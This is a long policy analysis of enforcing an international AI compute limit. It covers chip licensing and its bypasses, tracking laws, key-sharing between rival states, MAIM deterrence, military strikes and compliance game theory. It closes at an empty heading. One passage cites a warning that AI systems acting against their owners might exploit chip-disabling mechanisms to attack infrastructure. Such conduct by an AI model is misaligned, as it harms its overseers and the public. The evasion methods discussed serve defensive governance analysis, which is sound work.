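Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in just under a week. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that chips could slow down when their licence expires instead of halting. This would spare hospitals and other customers a sudden loss of service. However, the example cluster would still pass 10^24 FLOP in three days at a tenth of its normal speed.

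None of these steps requires a live connection. The owner can request licences by email and carry them into a sealed building on a memory stick. Disconnecting the chips from the network doesn't help a violator, because the meter keeps running down offline.

A violator could instead save up unused licences before starting a forbidden run. Petrie suggests that regulators issue new licences only after receiving signed evidence from the chips that earlier ones have been used. In his 2025 design, the chip generates a random number for each licence request and accepts only a licence issued for that number, so old licences and copies do not work.

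Petrie thought in 2024 that, in the best case, a licence check could be added to new and existing chips within a year by updating their firmware, the low-level software that controls them. Based on Nvidia's public documents, the H100 appears to have the necessary security features, but it is unclear whether it has enough protected memory left to record used licences. Owners would have to install the update, and the chip would then have to reject all earlier versions of the firmware.

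Firmware restrictions also depend on the chipmaker never releasing a faulty version. In 2021, Nvidia restricted some of its gaming chips to make them less attractive to cryptocurrency miners, and within weeks it accidentally published a driver that removed the restriction from one model. A similar mistake with licences could unlock every chip that can run the faulty version, and owners who wanted to cheat would decline the next update.

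### Building the check into the hardware

The more secure option in Petrie's 2025 paper would spread thousands of small circuits across each chip. Each circuit would check licences independently and control a simple operation that the chip needs to work, such as addition or routing data. A thief would have to defeat most of these circuits without damaging the parts they control. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would occupy about half a percent of an H100.

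Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would add a secure processor that supervises the AI chip. Scher and Thiergart explain that this processor could control which other chips the AI chip connects to, or save snapshots of its memory for inspectors to compare with the work the owner declared. A protective enclosure would destroy the chip if it detected tampering. The rules could change without new hardware, for instance if governments lowered the compute threshold. A FlexHEG could also block forbidden training while the same chips were still used to answer users' questions, whereas a simple licence can only allow or stop all use of a chip.

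In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart wrote that one version of remote disabling could probably be ready in under two years and fitted to existing chips, but that most of the methods they surveyed needed years of research first. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still described enforcement built into hardware as largely theoretical. Petrie expected new chips with hardware licensing to take two to four years.

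### How long a violator could continue

Suppose every chip in the example cluster holds a 30-day licence, and the regulator decides at a random point in the cycle to stop renewing. The chips then run for another 15 days on average, long enough to perform about 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Licence length | Average time left | FLOP in that time | Longest time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 12 hours | 1.7 × 10^24 | 1 day |
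| 7 days | 3.5 days | 1.2 × 10^25 | 7 days |
| 30 days | 15 days | 5.2 × 10^25 | 30 days |
| 90 days | 45 days | 1.6 × 10^26 | 90 days |

Fifteen days is much faster than most other responses. If detection and agreement take 50 days, as in the earlier example of a 100-day run, the chips stop on about day 65. But the violator would still have a partly trained model, and even one-day licences leave enough time, on average, to exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP.

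If all its licences expired together, a violator would begin the forbidden run just after a renewal, so that it had nearly 30 days before the next one. The regulator can prevent this by spreading the chips' expiry dates evenly over the 30 days. About 3,300 chips would then stop each day. The cluster would still do the equivalent of 15 days' work at full capacity, but it would start slowing down on the first day.

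The main advantage of a licensing system is that chips stop working unless the regulator renews their licences, so the operator has to persuade the regulator to keep renewing them. Sanctions and seizures, by contrast, require governments to act. The regulator can also correct a mistaken refusal within hours by issuing a new licence.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, the American bill closest to passing, covers only the tracking of chips' location. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and it may pass as part of the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support for the chip bills on 3 December 2026, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

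A bill in Congress would require chipmakers to track advanced chips and notify the government if they suspect that any have reached a prohibited user, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The bill would not give officials a way to disable chips they discover have been diverted.

The Chip Security Act's deadlines are long. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which gives the Commerce Department a year to require basic security measures instead of the original bill's 180 days. Commerce would have two years to assess stronger measures and another two to decide whether to require them. If the bill became law in December 2026, the basic measures could arrive as late as December 2027, and the stronger ones around the end of 2030, if at all.

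Companies might also be able to comply without any technology. Commerce could accept periodic inspections, though Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that predictable inspections give smugglers a chance to move the evidence. According to Infobae, an Argentine news outlet, sworn statements from companies would also be acceptable.

A sworn statement seems far too weak. Researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared five kinds of location check and concluded that only physical inspections and timed signals were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable (Tavenner 2026, *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview with one of the researchers). Across more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never caught more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals did. The researchers still want inspections to follow up suspicious results.

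### Foster's licensing bill and the industry's response

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters in May 2025 that he was planning a bill to track chips and to keep unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act, which he co-sponsors, covers only the tracking. Infobae reports that he intends to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require every advanced chip to verify its operating licence before connecting.

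Rep. Foster says Nvidia has privately accepted that it could implement the Chip Security Act. According to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), he told MIT Technology Review that the company's reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this", though "they never put anything in writing". In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm Foster's account.

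Foster's account is one politician's memory of private conversations, and he supports the bill, but other evidence makes it plausible. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, quotes Nvidia as saying that software for verifying location is "technically feasible to develop", and says that prototypes already run on H100s. The trade associations want the technology validated at global scale before any law requires it, which could postpone a law indefinitely if companies have no other reason to deploy it. Foster's account concerns the location requirements, so none of this establishes that Nvidia thinks operating licences are feasible.

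### What Fleet Intelligence can do

Nvidia announced its own tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. The customer installs an open-source program that sends data about each chip, including its location, to a service run by Nvidia. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that the program works on the H100's generation and the next two, and that the newer two can also confirm their identity cryptographically. The program can read data but cannot change how a chip behaves. Jacobs points out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that Nvidia has no technical means of turning off a chip that turns up in a forbidden country.

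The tool was voluntary at first, so a smuggler could choose not to install it. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud companies in the region had to opt in to become official Nvidia partners, which get preferred access to its chips. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would also require the tool from "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not said when the requirement begins, which chips it covers or what happens to a company that refuses. Nvidia also plans to keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no stated penalties for these checks either.

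Even perfect location tracking would miss some violations. TradingCenter's *Azioni Nvidia, controlli obbligatori per i neocloud esteri* explains that a cloud company could rent a server to a forbidden customer without moving it. The location check would still report the server's location correctly.

### Replacing the chips already in use

CBS News reports that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, about as many as the example cluster contains. Nvidia has not said how many of its chips are in use, but 100,000 is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counts worldwide, a total that includes other companies' products. Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* cites an Epoch AI estimate that Malaysia imported 275,000 Nvidia accelerators in 2024 and 2025. Even if all of the covered chips were in Malaysia, they would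 be little more than a third of that number.

Moving from tracking to licensing would take much longer if it required new chips. If designing them took two to four years and factories then made 5 million licensed chips a year, replacing 20.2 million old chips one for one would take another four years, or six to eight in total. If each new chip did the work of two old ones, the total would fall to four to six years. The production figure is illustrative, and both estimates assume that owners hand over their old chips.

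Governments might not be able to collect every old chip, because old chips would become more valuable to violators once new ones had restrictions. If governments collected 99% of the old stock, the missing 1% would be about 200,000 chips, enough to fill two example clusters. Waiting for old chips to fail would take many years, since about half could still be working after seven.

A firmware update is the only realistic way to make licensing widespread within a year or two. Governments could make the update a condition of receiving new chips, repairs or warranty service, and require proof from each chip that it can no longer run older versions. Most large companies would probably comply. Smuggled chips and chips from uncooperative manufacturers would remain outside the system. Huawei alone could produce enough chips to fill an example cluster within a year, so an agreement would need China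 to require licences in Huawei's chips as well. Inspectors would still have to find chips outside the system, but they could treat any powerful chip without a licence check as contraband.

### Stolen keys, outages and tampering

Licensing also creates dangers. Anyone who stole the regulator's private key could sign unlimited licences, and destroying every copy of the key would eventually disable all the chips permanently. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that criminals, or AI systems acting against their owners' wishes, might use a disabling mechanism to attack computing infrastructure. The paper suggests that remote enforcement may be justified only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high, and would limit it to cases where speed is particularly valuable.

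Backup copies in different countries protect the key from destruction but give thieves more places to steal it from. Petrie would also use a different key for each batch of chips, so that one theft does not compromise every batch. He adds that chipmakers should not decide who gets a licence, because refusing one could damage their business. They could still deliver licences that a regulator has approved.

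An accidental outage could also do serious damage. If the signing service failed for three days and licences expired evenly over a 30-day cycle, a tenth of all licensed chips would stop. The regulator could avoid this by renewing each licence a week early, but a violator could then keep training for an extra week after being refused renewal, enough for 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP on the example cluster. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup. That seems about right for large declared sites. A hospital with a handful of chips could have much longer licences, since it could not train a frontier model on so few chips.

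A violator with physical possession of the chips will have time to attack the mechanism. Petrie accepts that a firmware check is vulnerable to well-equipped attackers, but argues that many attacks would be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. If unlocking each chip cost $10,000, unlocking the example cluster would cost $1 billion, a third of the chips' purchase price. This would deter most companies, but a determined government might pay it. Petrie's hardware design is mainly meant to stop a secret $1 billion private project from unlocking more than 10,000 chips, and he treats resisting a state as a more ambitious goal. Until independent teams have attacked working prototypes, governments should assume that a great power could eventually defeat the system.

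### The dispute over kill switches

Nvidia publicly rejects the idea of a disabling mechanism. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips had no kill switches or backdoors and should never have them. He argued that hackers and hostile states could exploit a built-in way to disable a chip. His main example was the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption device with built-in government access. Researchers found security flaws in it. He accepted features like remotely wiping a lost phone, because the phone's owner chooses to use them.

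Part of this argument applies less to licences than to off commands, because a licensing system has no message that a hacker in the network could send to shut down a chip at once. But a hacker who blocked renewals for long enough would get the same result, and owners would still have no choice about using the system. The Clipper example also shows the risk of secret designs, which is a reason to publish a licensing mechanism and let outsiders attack it.

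On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip that the company had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for chip tracking and American experts' claims that the technology for remote shutdown was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and no public evidence showed that the H20 had one. But the suspicion was understandable, because Foster had announced his plan to stop unlicensed chips from starting up less than three months earlier.

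If the United States alone held the keys for disabling chips, China would be right to refuse the arrangement, because an American president could shut down Chinese data centres during a trade dispute and claim to be enforcing the limits. China would also have a strong reason to buy Huawei chips instead, which would leave more of its computing power outside the system.

### Sharing the keys between rival states

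Chips can require more than one signature, so no government has to control them alone. Which signatures are required determines who can stop a violation and who can abuse the system.

| Signatures needed | Who can stop a Chinese government run? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The host government's | Only China | A guilty government keeps signing |
| Both the American and the Chinese | Either country | Each can shut down the other's chips at will |
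| Any 6 of 9 governments | Any 4 that refuse | Signatories can come under pressure |

Host-government licences would help a state control its own companies but would not stop a training run that the state itself had ordered. Requiring both the American and Chinese governments to sign each licence would solve that problem for runs in either country, but it would also make retaliation easy. If the United States refused to renew Chinese licences, China could refuse to renew American ones, whether or not the accusation was true. American companies own far more AI chips than Chinese companies do, so the United States would lose more from a mutual shutdown and might be reluctant to refuse a licence even with good evidence of a violation.

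A panel of governments would make unilateral abuse harder. Petrie mentions two-thirds as a possible threshold for approval. On a panel of nine, a violator that was itself a member would need five others to sign to keep its chips running, and a thief would need six keys. A two-thirds threshold would also tolerate absences better than a unanimity rule. If each government independently had a 10% chance of being unable to sign on a given day, requiring all nine signatures would fail on 61% of days, while requiring six would fail on less than 1%. Refusals would not be independent, however, since allies tend to vote together, and neither the United States nor China would want a panel that its rival could dominate.

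Each country would also have to trust the chips themselves. The United States could order Nvidia to sign firmware that skips the licence check on American chips, and China could do the same with Huawei. Petrie's hardware design makes this harder by fixing the regulators' public keys permanently in the circuits. He recommends auditing the design, then taking apart a sample of finished chips to check that they match it. But permanent keys make it difficult to replace a signatory that leaves the agreement, so negotiators would have to settle who signs before production starts.

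*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that proposals for sharing this authority between jurisdictions still lack a detailed design. The cryptography already exists, and governments could test it on a few thousand chips in declared data centres without giving anyone power over other chips. A trial with one-week licences that require both countries' signatures would show within months how often renewals fail by accident, but not whether either government would refuse to sign when its rival could do the same in return.

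## Cyberattack, sabotage and military strikes

If a violator's chips need no licence, or its engineers have defeated the check, other states can still try to damage the training run, the chips or the building. A missile can reach the site within hours of an order, without the host government's cooperation. No state has openly attacked another to stop it from training an AI model, so the evidence comes from attacks on nuclear programmes and from Iranian strikes that hit commercial data centres in 2026.

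### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states deter any bid for AI dominance by threatening to disable the AI project behind it. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

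*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, sets out the premises of deterrence. A state that alone possessed superintelligence might develop new weapons so quickly that its rivals' nuclear forces no longer protected them. If it lost control of the system, every country would be in danger. Rivals would have a strong reason to stop the project in either case. Hendrycks and Khoja think rivals also have the means to stop it, because frontier training needs huge, hot data centres that are difficult to put underground, and security at most AI laboratories is lax.

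Hendrycks and his co-authors most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people and design their own successors. A state that discovered a rival doing this would respond in steps, which MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) lists as covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on AI sites and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the rival a chance to back down. Hendrycks and his co-authors also want governments to explain these steps to one another beforehand, build data centres far from cities, and reveal enough about the centres for rivals to tell a dangerous project from a consumer service.

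MAIM can work without a treaty, since each state decides for itself what threatens it. A compute agreement would give its members a measurable limit, inspectors and a procedure for deciding on a response. Members could also promise not to retaliate against justified force, as they do in the MIRI draft. A member that was attacked would at least have accepted the rule it broke, but a state that never joined would see little difference between an attack to enforce the agreement and one under MAIM.

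### Knowing when to attack

AI systems improve in small steps, and it is hard to say which one would justify an attack, whereas a missile launch is unmistakable. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem" in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. MIRI adds that using automated AI research as the trigger would mean acting very late, because a system that writes software for permitted purposes may also be able to do AI research.

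In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold worries that American spies might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a race to superintelligence. They might also miss a better algorithm that needs few chips. Senior American officials said that DeepSeek's R1 model surprised them in January 2025.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can deter without a precise trigger. American generals have said they might answer a destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. But an AI company improving its coding model might not know that it was approaching another government's limit, while anyone who attacks a power grid knows that it is an attack.

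A limit on compute would remove much of this vagueness, because it applies regardless of what a model can do. An agreement on such a limit would also avoid a circular problem that MIRI finds in MAIM, because inspections would come before any threat of attack. Under MAIM, states need inspections to see whether a rival has crossed the line, but they are supposed to obtain those inspections by threatening an attack over a line they cannot yet monitor.

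### Backups and spare clusters

Developers can restart a sabotaged run from a saved copy of the model, so MIRI expects attacks on training mostly to delay it. If an attack destroys the example cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents on day 60 of its 100-day run, a developer with a copy from day 59 in another building would have 41 days of work left at the cluster's original speed.

| Chips available afterward | Days until training resumes | Day the run finishes |
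|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10 | 111 |
| 25,000 | 10 | 234 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 480 |
| None until the developer rebuilds the site | 200 | 301 |

The times to resume are illustrative. A developer with an equally large spare cluster loses only 11 days, so an attack has to destroy most of the violator's computing power to cause a long delay. Partial damage causes even less delay. MIRI says Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have. If a similar attack ruined 11% of the example cluster's chips on day 60, the remaining 40 days of work would take 45 days, plus the time needed to remove the malware.

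Wildeford and Delaney point out that violators could spread training across many sites or build underground. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja do not directly answer the point about backups. They argue that MAIM is useful even if it only slows a rival, which has to spend money protecting its sites. They add that a rival reveals its intentions if it keeps going after several lesser attacks. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly expects deterrence to slow AI development rather than halt it permanently. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept making progress, but more slowly. MIRI's author had not seen even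 physical strikes halt development, though he acknowledges that the sample is small.

### The pressure to strike first

If each government expects the other to attack once superintelligence seems close, each has a reason to attack sooner. Arnold calls this a "preemptive spiral", and Mazarr warns of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Nuclear deterrence avoids some of this pressure because the victim can usually hit back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the difference with a formula. A nuclear first strike makes sense only if the prize is worth more than

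V = (I + (1 − π)D)/π

where I is the cost of attacking, D is the damage from retaliation, and π is the probability that the strike prevents retaliation. With I at 10 and D at 1,000, V is 9,100 if π is 0.1 but only about 122 if π is 0.9. Nuclear powers keep π low by protecting some of their weapons, for instance on submarines. In the model's AI race, the first state to build human-level AI dominates the others completely, so the threat of retaliation doesn't restrain it.

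Mazarr doubts that assumption. He expects advanced AI to arrive in many steps and unevenly across fields, so no single moment gives one country absolute power. If he is right, leaders will have less reason to panic. But he adds that leaders who believe in a sudden jump may act on that belief anyway.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger comes from racing to build superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They think agreed steps and more openness would make the race safer. This is a reasonable defence of talking to rivals, but a public policy of attacking AI projects may still convince their owners to hurry. Tying the use of force to large groups of chips would help because governments could act months or years before a system became dangerous and try inspections first.

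Mazarr would rather have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects while they disperse and protect their own. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience. Resilience could make a surprise attack less tempting, but it makes a compute limit harder to enforce, because dispersed, heavily defended data centres are harder to inspect and their owner has less to fear from breaking the rules.

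### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Governments have several times attacked nuclear sites in the hope of delaying a weapons programme. The physical damage is usually clearer than the delay.

| Attack | Target | Physical effect | Estimates of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel on Iraq, June 1981 | The Osirak reactor, before it held fuel | Reactor destroyed | From several years to none |
| Israel on Syria, September 2007 | A nearly finished reactor near Deir ez-Zor | Reactor destroyed | No known attempt to rebuild |
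| Stuxnet, 2009–2010 | Centrifuges at Natanz, Iran | About 1,000 of 9,000 centrifuges damaged | From two years to almost none |
| Israel and the United States on Iran, June 2025 | Natanz, Fordow, Isfahan and other sites | Severe damage to enrichment plants | From a few months to two years |

Analysts have argued for decades about the effects of the Osirak raid. In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, Reiter questions whether the raid substantially delayed Iraq's nuclear programme, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium. In another paper, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005), he wrote that the raid may even have hastened the programme. In a State Department assessment from August 1981, American officials called the setback temporary and said that the raid might have increased Iraq's interest in nuclear weapons,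 according to The Independent (2021).

*The Begin Doctrine*, from the Israeli research institute INSS, argues that the attacks on Iraq and Syria delayed their nuclear programmes for much longer than the technical damage alone would have. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which uses new Iraqi sources, finds that the raid on Iraq led it to start a secret weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced it onto a slower technical route. Ten years later, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. It took the 1991 Gulf War and years of intrusive inspections to dismantle the programme, so the raid alone at best gained time.

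Syria is the strongest example in favor of strikes. It had relied on North Korea to build the reactor that was bombed and could not easily replace it. But international inspectors began investigating in 2008, and civil war broke out in 2011, so nobody can tell how much of the long delay to Syria's nuclear program came from the bombing.

Even the short-term effect of Stuxnet, a worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, is uncertain. Obama administration officials estimated that it delayed Iran's nuclear programme by 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka analysed inspection data in 2013 and concluded that the worm had not been very effective and may have benefited Iran in the end. Iran replaced the broken centrifuges and later installed thousands more.

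President Trump said that the 2025 strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear sites, but within days a leaked early assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay to Iran's programme at a few months. In July, the Pentagon estimated one to two years. International inspectors could not check where about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% was. If Iran still has it, that uranium matters more than the state of the buildings. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American preemption of Iran's programme. That precedent is worrying because the bombing largely ended the inspections that could have shown what was left.

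The strikes also failed to end the conflict. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, hitting military and government targets and killing its supreme leader, according to *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes* (Goel, 2026).

### The data centres hit in the Gulf

Iran retaliated against targets across the Gulf. Amazon confirmed that drones had struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and that another drone had landed near a third, in Bahrain, and damaged it (quoted in AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters*, 2026). The strikes damaged the buildings and their power supply, and water used to fight the fires caused further damage.

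Recovery has been very slow. The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* reported in September that sites in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline after more than six months. Amazon gave no date for finishing repairs. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon also said it could not recover data held only in one of its three Emirati zones, which are separate groups of data centres. The delay in Bahrain is not due to the first attack alone, because cruise missiles hit the data centre there months later, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*.

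Most customers nevertheless resumed work in other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach. A violator could resume a training run the same way if it had enough chips elsewhere. If it had none, a six-month outage would delay a 100-day run by much more than 100 days.

These were ordinary cloud sites. The Wall Street Journal notes that AI data centres tend to be much larger and so easier to hit, and that each gigawatt of capacity costs at least $50 billion. Emirati officials have discussed building underground and installing drone defences, measures that would also protect a violator.

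### How data centres differ from nuclear sites

Like nuclear reactors, large data centres are hard to hide and expensive to replace, and may depend on foreign suppliers. Destroying a fuelled reactor can spread radioactive material, which gives an attacker a reason to strike before the reactor starts operating. Destroying a data centre carries no such risk, so governments can issue a warning and wait for better evidence while the model is far from finished.

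Plutonium is in one place at a time and takes months or years to replace, but a finished model can be copied to another country before a strike. Delaying a violator also achieves less in AI, because the compute needed for a given result falls over time. If it falls threefold each year, a violator delayed by two years could repeat the example run with about 11,000 chips instead of 100,000, and the smaller building needed to house them might be hard to find by satellite.

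Attacking a data centre can also disrupt services the public uses, which is rarely true of attacking a nuclear weapons site. When the Gulf data centres failed, banking apps and business services went down too. The data centre may also have a foreign owner. Iran damaged an American company's property in two countries that had not launched the February attack, and a government enforcing a compute limit could draw in bystanders the same way.

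### When international law permits force

The UN Charter bans the use or threat of force against another state. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that a threat to use force is unlawful if using that force would be unlawful. A state would therefore need a legal basis for the physical attacks in MAIM before publicly threatening them.

The UN Charter permits self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Training a model is not an armed attack. Some governments accept force against an attack that is about to happen, but most reject force against a danger that might develop later. Israel called the Osirak raid defensive, but the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned it. Shafaq News' *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981* cites evidence that Israel had exaggerated what the reactor could produce. A government that wanted to bomb a data centre could easily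 exaggerate what a model might do.

Hendrycks and Khoja think a bid for dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war, and they expect opinion to change as governments come to understand the danger. Opinion may change, but a government that relied on this argument today would probably be breaking the law.

The UN Security Council can authorise force against a threat to peace, as it did in 1990 after Iraq invaded Kuwait, unless a permanent member vetoes it. A compute treaty could not bypass the veto by declaring strikes lawful, because the UN Charter prevails over other treaties. Parties to the treaty might instead consent in advance to the use of force on their own territory. Turkey made a similar argument when it invaded Cyprus in 1974. It cited a treaty that let it "take action" to protect the island's constitution, and lawyers still dispute whether this included force.

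A cyberattack that destroys equipment can also be a use of force. The law is less settled on cyberattacks that only interrupt a training run. A state injured by a treaty violation may take countermeasures, which are otherwise illegal acts, if they are proportionate and involve no force. This rule could let treaty members disrupt a violator's training run without damaging its chips, normally after asking it to stop. The rule would not apply to a country that never joined, because that country has not violated the treaty.

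Even when a state may lawfully use force, it may attack only military targets. A data centre is a civilian building unless it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. If a data centre is used both to train a military model and to host a hospital's records, it may become a lawful target, but the attacker must still weigh the expected harm to civilians and try to reduce it. Merely exceeding a FLOP limit in a commercial training run would probably not make a data centre a military target.

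### Which violators force could stop

Force is most likely to work against a small state that has no nuclear weapons or powerful protector, keeps most of its imported chips at one or two known sites, and cannot replace them. The strike on Syria's reactor is the closest precedent. The state's chip supply would have to be cut off first, because otherwise it could order replacements. Private violators are easier to stop with police, and the host government can send its own or invite them from abroad. Small hidden clusters are vulnerable once someone finds them, but by then they may have used as much training compute as a strict limit allows.

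A threat to attack a nuclear-armed great power is hardly believable. An attacker that destroyed the example cluster would start a war to remove about 9% of the 1.12 million frontier chips that Epoch AI attributes to China. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China would have to consider that risk before sabotaging an American training run, even if it used only a cyberattack.

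Governments that want to keep force as a last resort must agree on its limits in peacetime. They should define the trigger in chips or FLOP and decide who checks the evidence. They should give the operator a deadline, probably a day or two, to stop training and let inspectors in. They should also keep hospital and banking services out of large training sites, rule out attacks on wider power and communications networks, and specify what the violator must do for the attacks to end.

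Military commanders would need a direct line to their counterparts, so that the violator did not mistake a limited strike for the start of a larger attack. National retaliation policies would also need to match the agreement. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States commit to specific responses, such as sanctions, to attacks on its AI infrastructure, and that it keep the detailed policy largely secret while publishing a deliberately vague version. If that policy made no exception for enforcement, the United States could be obliged to punish an action it had agreed to permit.

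## Enforcement against a great power

Rules for limited strikes are of little use if the violator is the United States or China. These two states would do most of the enforcing and are also the most capable of cheating. Both can retaliate and can veto action by the UN Security Council.

People who accept this draw different conclusions. Some think that nothing can enforce a limit against either country, so governments should concentrate on companies and smaller states. Others think a limit can be enforced because each country can badly hurt the other, by cutting off trade or by sabotage, as in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A more modest view is that both will comply as long as each prefers the agreement to an open race and expects its own cheating to restart it.

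These views differ on what a great power will do after someone exposes its violation. If nothing constrains it, it will continue the violation. If its vulnerability constrains it, it will stop when the threatened harm is large enough. If its own preferences constrain it, it will stop only if it still wants what the agreement provides.

### Compliance as a repeated game

Game theorists study the preference view with a repeated game, in which the same players face the same choice again and again and can react to what the other did before. Suppose that each year the United States and China both decide whether to keep the limit. For either country:

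- R is the value of a year in which both keep the limit.
- T is the value of a year in which it cheats while the other complies.
- P is the value of a year of open racing.
- δ, between 0 and 1, is how much it values a benefit next year compared with the same benefit now.
- p is the probability that the other country discovers its cheating within the year.

Assume that T is larger than R and R is larger than P, and that both countries race permanently from the year after either discovers cheating. A country then complies if

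T − R ≤ p × δ/(1 − δ) × (R − P)

The left side is the one-year gain from cheating, and the right side is the discounted value of the continued restraint that cheating puts at risk. The factor δ/(1 − δ) equals δ + δ² + δ³ + …, which is what one unit a year, starting next year, is worth today.

Let R be 10, T be 20, P be 4 and δ be 0.9, and let detection be certain. By cheating, the country gains 10 but loses 9 × 6 = 54, so it complies. It would still comply if the chance of detection fell to 19% a year.

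| Change from the example | Gain from cheating | Expected future loss | Complies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 54 | Yes |
| Detection falls to 10% | 10 | 5.4 | No |
| δ falls to 0.5 | 10 | 6 | No |
| Racing becomes almost as good as restraint (P = 9) | 10 | 9 | No |

A leader near the end of a term may care little about later years. Donald Trump has two years left in office, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. A president who counted only this year and the next would see a future loss of 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, less than the gain, and would cheat. Forgiveness also weakens deterrence. If the violator expects the other country to return to the agreement after two years of racing, its loss falls from 54 to about 10.3, barely more than the gain.

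The last row of the table is probably the most relevant to current politics. A government that expects to win the race values it highly, so threatening to restart the race does little to deter that government.

### How a decisive lead breaks the result

The model assumes that the injured country can still race after it discovers the cheating. A single undetected training run might make this impossible. Let w be the probability that a year of cheating produces a lead the other country can never close, and let D be the total value of that lead. Even if discovery is certain at the end of the year, cheating is now worth

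T + δ[wD + (1 − w)P/(1 − δ)]

Compliance is worth R/(1 − δ), or 100 in the example. Cheating is worth 56 if w, the chance of a decisive lead, is zero. If D is 1,000, each percentage point of w adds about 8.6, so cheating becomes the better choice once w exceeds about 5%. A harsher punishment doesn't help, because the winner can ignore it. A country that fears its rival will cheat also has a reason to cheat first.

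Mazarr's argument that AI will advance in many uneven steps implies a small w, in which case the ordinary result holds. Scher and colleagues would dispute the sign of D, since they expect superintelligence to kill its builders along with everyone else. Suppose a winner gains 1,000 if it controls its system and loses 1,000 if it doesn't. With w at 20%, cheating is worthwhile only if the leader thinks the chance of keeping control is above 64%. The numbers are arbitrary, but the example suggests that convincing evidence about the danger could do more to keep a great power in compliance than another round of sanctions.

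### Three violations by Moscow

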